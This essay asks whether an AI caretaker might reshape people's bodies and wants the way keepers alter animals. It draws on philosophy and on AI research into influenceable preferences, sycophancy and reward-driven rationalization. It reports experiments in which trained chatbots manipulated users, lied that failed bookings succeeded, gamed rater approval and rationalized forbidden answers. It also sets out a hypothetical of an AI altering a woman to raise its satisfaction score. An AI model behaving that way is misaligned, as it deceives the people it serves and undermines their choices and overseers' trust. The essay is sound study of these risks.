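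The article responds to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that competition between companies and militaries amounts to natural selection and will make AI systems selfish. It accepts that natural selection can act on software, but argues that blind selection produces selfishness, whereas breeders can select against it, as they did with dogs. Another online post, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, similarly compares breeding to training, in which developers adjust a model step by step to improve its performance. Developers choose the text and tasks a model is trained on, much as breeders choose an animal's surroundings, and the post points out that people bred dogs specifically to be aligned with humans.

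This is a good reply to the fear that every powerful AI must want to dominate, but it is less reassuring about care. The article quotes Darwin's remark that breeders "can act only on external and visible characters," and developers have a similar problem. Belyaev's team bred foxes that wagged their tails, and the descendants did so a great deal. A company that rewards a model for pleasing its users may get one that is very good at pleasing them but does not necessarily want what is good for them. Selecting for friendliness would not stop such a model from changing its users if that turned out to be an easy way to please them.

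People control the reproduction of AI systems while they decide which ones to build, but they would lose much of that control if AI systems took over the design of their successors. Even a perfectly obedient AI could reshape some people if others ordered it to. For example, the directors of a short-staffed nursing home might want it to make residents quieter.

### Is a kind master still a master?

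The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks we should refuse to live under an AI even if it cared about people and never harmed anyone. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) relies on the work of Philip Pettit, who revived an older republican idea of freedom. On this idea, a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her choices at will, even if they never do.

Pettit calls this domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could otherwise make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge them. Laws can interfere without dominating if citizens can contest them and, as a last resort, overthrow the government. A superintelligence could defeat any attempt to overthrow it. Sparrow, who writes that "the pets of kind owners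 are still pets," therefore concludes that it would dominate us however kind it was.

Sparrow does not think engineers could guarantee the AI's kindness by ensuring only that it never wanted to harm us, because it still could if it did want to. It would have to be unable to want to harm us, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives would also be risky, because its idea of our interests might drift away from our own. He concludes that we have strong reason to stop any research that could produce a superintelligence.

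Morgan Luck answered in the same journal, *AI & Society*, that this argument proves too much. Luck replaces the friendly AI with God. A perfectly good God could still interfere in our choices, and we could not overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. If Sparrow is right, we should want God not to exist. Luck thinks this would surprise many people who like the republican idea of freedom.

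An atheist who finds the idea of a heavenly ruler oppressive will not be persuaded by comparing an AI caretaker to God, and Sparrow could agree with her. The comparison also assumes a lot about the AI's goodness. In the account Luck uses, God's goodness follows from his other attributes, whereas an AI's goodness would depend on the engineers who built it.

Luck's second argument is secular. He describes a future in which people use a friendly AI to transform themselves. The technology makes them decadent, and they decide to attack every civilization that might threaten their luxury. In one version, the AI cannot act against their interests and the attack succeeds, while in another the AI stops them. The second future is clearly better, so Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, as much as we can have while leaving a good ruler able to interfere for the right reasons. He compares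 this with childhood, citing the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents need some power to dominate their children to care for them properly.

The example shows that total freedom from interference is not always worth preserving. But it concerns people who are about to destroy others, and a power to stop mass murder doesn't include a power to make people placid because placid people are less trouble. The comparison with parents is also limited, because most parents give up their power as their children grow, and a good childhood prepares a child to live without that care, while pets always depend on their keepers. Luck does not claim that adults are like children, and he is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

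Sparrow's objection applies equally whether or not the AI ever alters anyone, so it doesn't distinguish a caretaker that respects people as they are from one that changes them. But Sparrow does see one way the AI's power alone could change people. He expects them to pander to it, as dogs and cats work to please us, in case it turns against them.

His use of Pettit's "eyeball test" also shows a special danger in altering people. People pass the test if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, which assumes that they have an accurate sense of how much power others hold over them. Ordinary subjects of a powerful AI would fail. But if the AI made them less fearful, they might pass even though it had as much power over them as before, just as a tame fox can look calmly at its keeper.

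### What convenience could mean for a machine

An AI caretaker would lack many of the motives that lead people to alter their animals. It has no furniture to protect, barking would not disturb its sleep, and it would not get tired working at night. It would still have some reasons to prefer people who were easier to look after.

The simplest reason an AI might reshape people is to save resources. If it had other uses for energy, land or computing power, smaller or fewer people with modest wants would leave more for those uses. Another reason is to make people more predictable. An AI that plans the food supply for billions of people could waste less if they rarely changed their minds, and people who never tried to switch it off would be less of a threat to it. *Living with AGI*, a forum post, describes engineered happiness as one of the most effective ways for such a system to secure long-term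 stability.

The AI might also reshape people to improve its own score. Its makers would need some measure of how well it looked after people, perhaps their reported satisfaction or the number of complaints. Making people easier to satisfy would improve the score even if their conditions stayed the same. The AI could justify this without the slight self-deception a human keeper usually needs to justify declawing, because it could truthfully report that its measure of welfare had improved.

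The strongest objection is that an AI capable of running the world might be rich enough to accommodate nearly everyone, whereas nursing homes and pig farmers are often short of staff or money. The fourth step would then matter much less. However, wealth protects people only if the AI accepts a solution that is good enough. An AI that always looks for the cheapest solution will alter people whenever that costs slightly less than accommodating them, however rich it is. Darrach's article describes early programs by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that accepted an answer once it was good enough. A caretaker that worked like that would be much safer to live with.

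### People can object, unless someone changes what they want

The biggest difference between pets and people is that people can speak. They can say what they would lose from an alteration, refuse it and organize against it. They can also set conditions before they hand over any power.

This protects them only while somebody has to listen to them. Anne McDonald could say what she thought of growth attenuation, but K.M.'s guardian never questioned the witnesses who wanted her sterilized. It also assumes that the caretaker doesn't shape what people say they want. An AI that could change what people want could get their sincere consent to almost anything, including the change itself once it was complete.

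Philosophers have studied a milder form of this problem, which they call adaptive preferences. These are wants that have shrunk to fit what people can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's wants adjust without his noticing and his frustration goes away, though he has learned nothing about the grapes. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

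Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, applied the idea to poverty in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes severely malnourished women in a dry part of southern India whose village had no reliable clean water. The women apparently felt no anger about their situation before a government program encouraged them to think about it. A survey of their satisfaction would have missed much of what was wrong. Nussbaum proposed judging a society by what people are able to do and be. Her list of these capabilities includes bodily health, bodily integrity and control over one's surroundings.

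The idea is risky when a caretaker uses it, because it gives the caretaker a reason to ignore what people say. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who writes about disability, has objected to the habit of dismissing disabled people as merely adapted when they report that their lives are good. An AI could dismiss what anyone says in the same way. It could argue, perhaps sometimes correctly, that people value struggle and independence only because they grew up in a world where they needed both, and that it is freeing them from an old adaptation.

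Engineered wants would also be harder to detect than the fox's. If someone lowered the branch, the fox might well find the grapes sweet again, which would show that he had called them sour because he couldn't reach them. People whom an AI had altered not to want children might still refuse even if it offered them every help in raising a family, so their wants would look settled and genuine. Checking people against Nussbaum's list would reveal more, since a sterilized person has plainly lost an ability. But it could miss the loss of a wish to travel, because someone without that wish can still, in principle, go anywhere.

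So people's contentment after an alteration would be a weak defense of it, just as a tame fox's tail-wagging is a weak defense of its cage. The Human Progress article mentions a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that was bred to want to be eaten and recommends itself to diners. One diner is appalled, and his friends ask whether he would rather eat an animal that doesn't want to be eaten. The friends have a point about the meal, but the cow's enthusiasm doesn't show whether anyone should have bred it.

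Better evidence would come from what informed people wanted before the change, and from people who never had it. *Are we the Wolves now?* ends with the question of whether an AI would let a few wolf packs survive in the wild. A group of unaltered people would give everyone else something to compare themselves with, much as intact cats showed what declawing had done. They could also still complain.

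### Changes people ask for

This argument does not rule out people changing themselves. They already take antidepressants, have vasectomies and train themselves to be calmer, and an AI might offer much better versions of all three. A man who asks for help with his temper because he is frightening his children has judged it by his own standards. He is much closer to Elster's Stoic than to Elster's fox. If an AI reduced his anger because angry people are harder to house, the result might be the same, but he would not have made the decision.

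A request is good evidence of what someone wants if the person understood the change, could have refused it without penalty and had a decent alternative. The last condition is the hardest to meet when the AI also controls how people live. A tenant whose landlord bans clawed cats may sincerely ask a veterinarian to declaw her cat. An AI that housed people in small, dull apartments and then offered a pill for restlessness might likewise receive millions of sincere requests. Those requests could be sensible given the apartments, but someone would have to offer people better apartments first to find out whether they wanted the pill for itself.

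Heritable changes raise another difficulty because they also affect descendants, who did not ask for them. A couple can decide that they would be happier with less ambition, but if they also edit it out of their embryos, they make that choice for their children. The children may be content with it, and they may also be less able than their parents to question it.

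## How an AI could score well by changing what people want

An AI caretaker judged by people's satisfaction could raise its score by making them easier to satisfy. It could do this because people have influenceable preferences, meaning ones that the system trying to satisfy them can also change.

### A caretaker's arithmetic

Suppose an AI looks after a woman who likes to roam. On a ten-point scale, she rates confinement 3 and freedom 9. Letting her roam uses resources worth 5 points. The AI could instead use resources worth 1 point to alter her so that she also rated confinement 9. The table shows her ratings minus these amounts.

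| What the AI does | Score by her satisfaction afterwards | Score by her original wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her confined | 3 | 3 |
| Lets her roam | 9 − 5 = 4 | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| Alters her and leaves her confined | 9 − 1 = 8 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

If the AI goes by her satisfaction afterwards, alteration wins easily. If it goes by her original wishes, alteration comes last.

An AI that averaged the two measures would still favor alteration, by 5 points to 4. Freedom would score higher only if her original wishes got more than two-thirds of the weight.

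### A model in which wishes can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this problem. AI researchers usually describe a decision problem by listing the possible situations, the actions the AI can take, the chance that each action leads to each new situation, and a reward function that scores every step. The AI looks for the way of acting with the highest expected total score. In this standard description, the reward function represents what a person wants and doesn't change.

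Carroll and colleagues allow a person's reward function to change. Their model includes her mental state as well as her situation. The mental state covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each mental state has its own reward function. An action can change the situation, the mental state or both. The same person may therefore score the same step differently at different times, and the AI's designers have to decide which score counts.

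In one example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone, which scores 0. Bob now scores each showing at −100, but he would score each one at +100 if he became a conspiracy theorist. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, showing him conspiracy theories totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

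Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases with two sets of preferences and a change that cannot be reversed. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than any available without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a different story, in which the influence looks desirable. If Bob hated mathematics until a teacher got him through the first few lessons, they could describe a good education. We can't tell from the model alone which story applies, so we can't conclude from it that the AI should always ignore the later Bob.

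### Eight ways to choose whose wishes count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could pursue when wishes change, and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose wishes count | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards changing her early so that later moments score better |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores what she wanted before the AI influenced her |
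| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock her into wishes she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | Gives no credit for helping her develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided they develop as they would have without the AI | May leave the AI almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Still permits quick manipulation, and makes the AI less capable |
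| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgment |
| ParetoUD | All the sets she could come to have, each of which must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Often rules out everything except doing nothing |

Several of these flaws already matter. Recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time roughly follow the real-time objective. Standard chatbot training, in which people compare answers after reading them, is closer to the final-reward objective and creates an incentive to win raters over with flattery. Planning only one step ahead removes some of these incentives but not all. A system that considers only the next click will still choose clickbait, because users lose trust only later.

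The initial-reward objective gives the AI no reason to change a person's wishes, because the new wishes will never count, but the AI can still change them as a side effect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

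ParetoUD, which the team proposed, is the most cautious, and it can be too cautious to help the woman who likes to roam. It forbids altering her, because by her original wishes that scores 2, against 3 for doing nothing. But it also has to take into account the wishes of the altered woman she could become, who would rate confinement 9. By those wishes, doing nothing scores 9, while paying for her freedom scores only 4 once the AI counts its own costs, even if she still rates freedom itself 9. So the possibility of altering her is enough to rule out freeing her.

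The model assumes that the AI knows all the wishes a person could have and how each action would change them. Real systems would have to guess, which makes the problem harder. The model also assumes that the AI has the option of doing nothing, but it is unclear what that would mean for a caretaker that already runs someone's home.

The objectives err in different directions, though, and the errors are not equally serious. An AI that wrongly withholds a welcome change can usually make it later, but it may be unable to undo an unwelcome one. This is a good reason to prefer an objective that is too cautious over one that is too permissive for lasting changes to minds and bodies.

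### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could teach a language model to manipulate the people who rate it. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, these users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and gave it better ratings if it encouraged them.

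Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging them. The team then made only 2% of the simulated users reward bad advice. The model learned to recognize these users from clues in their background and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change after this training.

In another setting, a chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. The team then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking, which left them with no reason to complain about not getting a ticket. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

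The experiment used no real people, and the team designed some users to reward harm. It therefore shows what training can produce when some ratings are easy to manipulate, but not how often that happens in practice. The team got similar results with larger models from another family, Gemma 2.

OpenAI had a milder problem with real users in April 2025, after it updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check. Other changes in the update may also have contributed. Users in a small trial liked the new version, and OpenAI released it although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off.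 The company began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes a plan to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people come to regret. It would not protect the woman who likes to roam, because the alteration would leave her permanently satisfied.

### Flattery, dependence and independent judgment

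Later research has measured what flattery does to real people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side, on average, in 51% of 2,000 online forum posts where the forum's members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

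The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI over eight turns. Some were given a sycophantic AI, which tended to take their side, and others were given one that was not sycophantic. Those with the sycophantic AI afterward rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again. In a separate experiment with imagined conflicts, telling participants that the advice came from an AI rather than a person did not significantly change its effect on these judgments.

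The live-chat experiment compared two AI systems, so part of the gap may come from the other AI talking people out of their first opinion. It also measured what participants intended just after one conversation, not whether they later apologized. Even so, participants preferred the AI that left them less willing to make amends, so a company that trains its AI on users' approval has a reason to build more like it.

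Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of lost independence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They used another Claude model to rate whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or take over personal decisions. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorting beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but fewer than 1% of those about software.

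Some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages word for word, sometimes over more than 50 exchanges. A few who sent them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me." But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risks got more thumbs-up than average.

The team found no case in which a user had clearly adopted value judgments that were not their own. But they looked for signs such as regret, and could have missed people whose values had really changed, who would have nothing to regret. The ratings are also rough. The team reports over 95% agreement with human raters, but counts ratings one level apart as agreeing, on a scale with only four levels. Sharma and McCain did the research at Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, though they published several findings unfavorable to its product.

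Two other studies looked at people's willingness to think for themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less likely to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. In one of its experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for withholding judgment. Anyone less than 50% sure would have earned more, on average, by withholding judgment.

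*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) draws on focus groups and written survey answers from software engineering students. Some came to rely on AI so heavily that when they got stuck, they asked it for more help instead of repairing their own understanding. Others later took back control, helped by course changes that gave them room to learn the subject, but some never did. The study can't show how common either outcome is, but it shows that this kind of dependence, unlike surgery, can be reversed.

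### Reasoning that follows the reward

Keepers of animals often find good reasons for doing what suits them, as Kunda's work on motivated reasoning would predict. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found something similar in a language model. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct to write out their reasoning before answering, as many models do, and rewarded each copy for one kind of answer. One learned to comply with harmful requests. Others learned to recommend the safe option or the risky one, or to prefer either a small reward now or a larger one later.

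Howe and Carroll then gave each copy a written set of principles (a "constitution") that required the opposite. As training went on, the models followed these principles less and less. In their written reasoning, they increasingly reinterpreted the principles to support the forbidden answer rather than openly rejecting them. A model told to seek the greatest long-term benefit recommended the immediate reward, on the grounds that "I may not even need it in a year." Another justified writing a racist essay by arguing that it would make people angry and so help fight racism.

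It is hard to know what drove a person's decision, but here the researchers had chosen the reward themselves. When they rewarded caution, the model's reasoning favored caution even where the stated principles called for risk, and when they rewarded risk, it favored risk. This is strong evidence that the reward, rather than the stated principles, shaped the conclusion. The written reasoning may still be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, even if that process was biased. The reasoning also sometimes led another copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct, without the extra training, to approve answers it would otherwise have rejected.

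A second model scored how strained the reasoning was, from 1 to 5. When one author independently rated 50 examples, the two scores matched in 27 cases and came within one point in 46. But Howe and Carroll trained only one small model and ran each experiment once. All of the training conflicted with the later principles, which they admit a leading AI company would be unlikely to do. In most tests, they also told the model to give its preferred answer before going through the principles, which encourages it to make excuses for that answer. The effect usually appeared without that instruction, but less consistently.

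The therapy chatbot in the earlier experiment gave reasons more like a keeper's. When Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Nobody had trained it to give that reason. The researchers suspect it had adopted in its reasoning the arguments it used on users, but they could not confirm this.

### From conversation to biology

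These systems produced text and did not alter anyone's body. Their measured effects on real people were mostly modest changes in belief or intention after short conversations. Someone who feels surer that she won an argument can still doubt herself. To reshape human biology, an AI would need access to drugs, surgery or gene editing, people or machines to carry out its plans, and some way around doctors, courts and the patients.

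To score well by changing what people want, an AI would also have to plan over years. Williams and colleagues trained models on conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but they thought their training method was too unstable for a fair test.

The experiments do support the first part of the worked example. When a system's score depends on people's reactions, training can lead it to change those reactions without meeting the need behind them. Chatbot experiments can't show whether an AI would use a drug as readily as a sentence, because that depends on what the AI could do, what resources that would take and what its developers had trained it not to do.

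### What developers' rules cover

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI points out that its document, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering update. Under the 2025 versions, a model was also not supposed to steer users toward its own agenda, including by manipulating them psychologically or hiding relevant facts.

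Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and not to exploit their weaknesses. It says that influence Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing is a warning sign. It accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection, so Claude can write a program for someone without teaching them to code.

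These are sensible rules, and the disclosure test would catch the booking chatbot that talked people out of their trips. It would be less useful against a caretaker that openly offered confined people a drug to make them content.

A model also has to follow its rules after training. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite having a written rule against flattery, partly because its release checks didn't include a test for flattery. OpenAI has since promised to add one, and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release even when trial users like the model. These changes address the failure better than more rules would.

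### When is a change of values legitimate?

A ban on all influence would rule out teaching and therapy, so several researchers have tried to separate acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes "bounded influence," which limits how much a system may shift a person's preferences at each step and in total over a set period. Designers would measure the shift against a baseline suited to the setting, such as minimal intervention or, in education, what a human tutor would have done.

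Limits like these would prevent sudden changes, but they have to cover the right period. If an AI could raise the woman's rating of confinement by half a point a year, the rating would go from 3 to 9 in twelve years. A strict limit on the total change would prevent that, but it might also stop her from changing as much as many people do at university. The size of a change can help show when to investigate, but it is a poor guide to whether the change is good.

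How the change came about is more informative. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgments shift while they give feedback to an AI. If someone changes her mind after thinking about all the information, the AI should follow her new view, but if she has merely stopped paying attention to some of it, there is a case for ignoring the change. The two kinds of change can look identical in the data, so designers need to know why her answers changed.

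This helps with the woman who likes to roam. Her new rating deserves respect if she reads about the dangers outside, talks to people who have stayed in and people who have left, and decides she prefers to stay, but not if the AI got the same rating by putting something in her food. An AI could follow a person's considered changes of mind but get no credit for changes it had caused without her agreement. It would then have no reason to drug her, though somebody else would have to check which changes it had caused.

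Designers also have to avoid giving an AI a permanent set of values to aim for. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticizes methods that do this, because societies change their minds. An AI that had locked in the majority opinions of 1950 would have resisted many changes that people now welcome. The paper also cites Kanwal and Tran (2026), who argue that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, should focus on regulating how these systems influence changes in people's preferences.

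Children are the hardest case for any of these proposals. An adult had wishes before she met the AI, and others can compare her later wishes with them. A child raised with an AI tutor from the age of two has no such record, and the tutor may have influenced every value she holds at twenty. Her parents and teachers also shape her values, but there are many of them, they disagree with one another, and she can usually find someone who thinks they were wrong.
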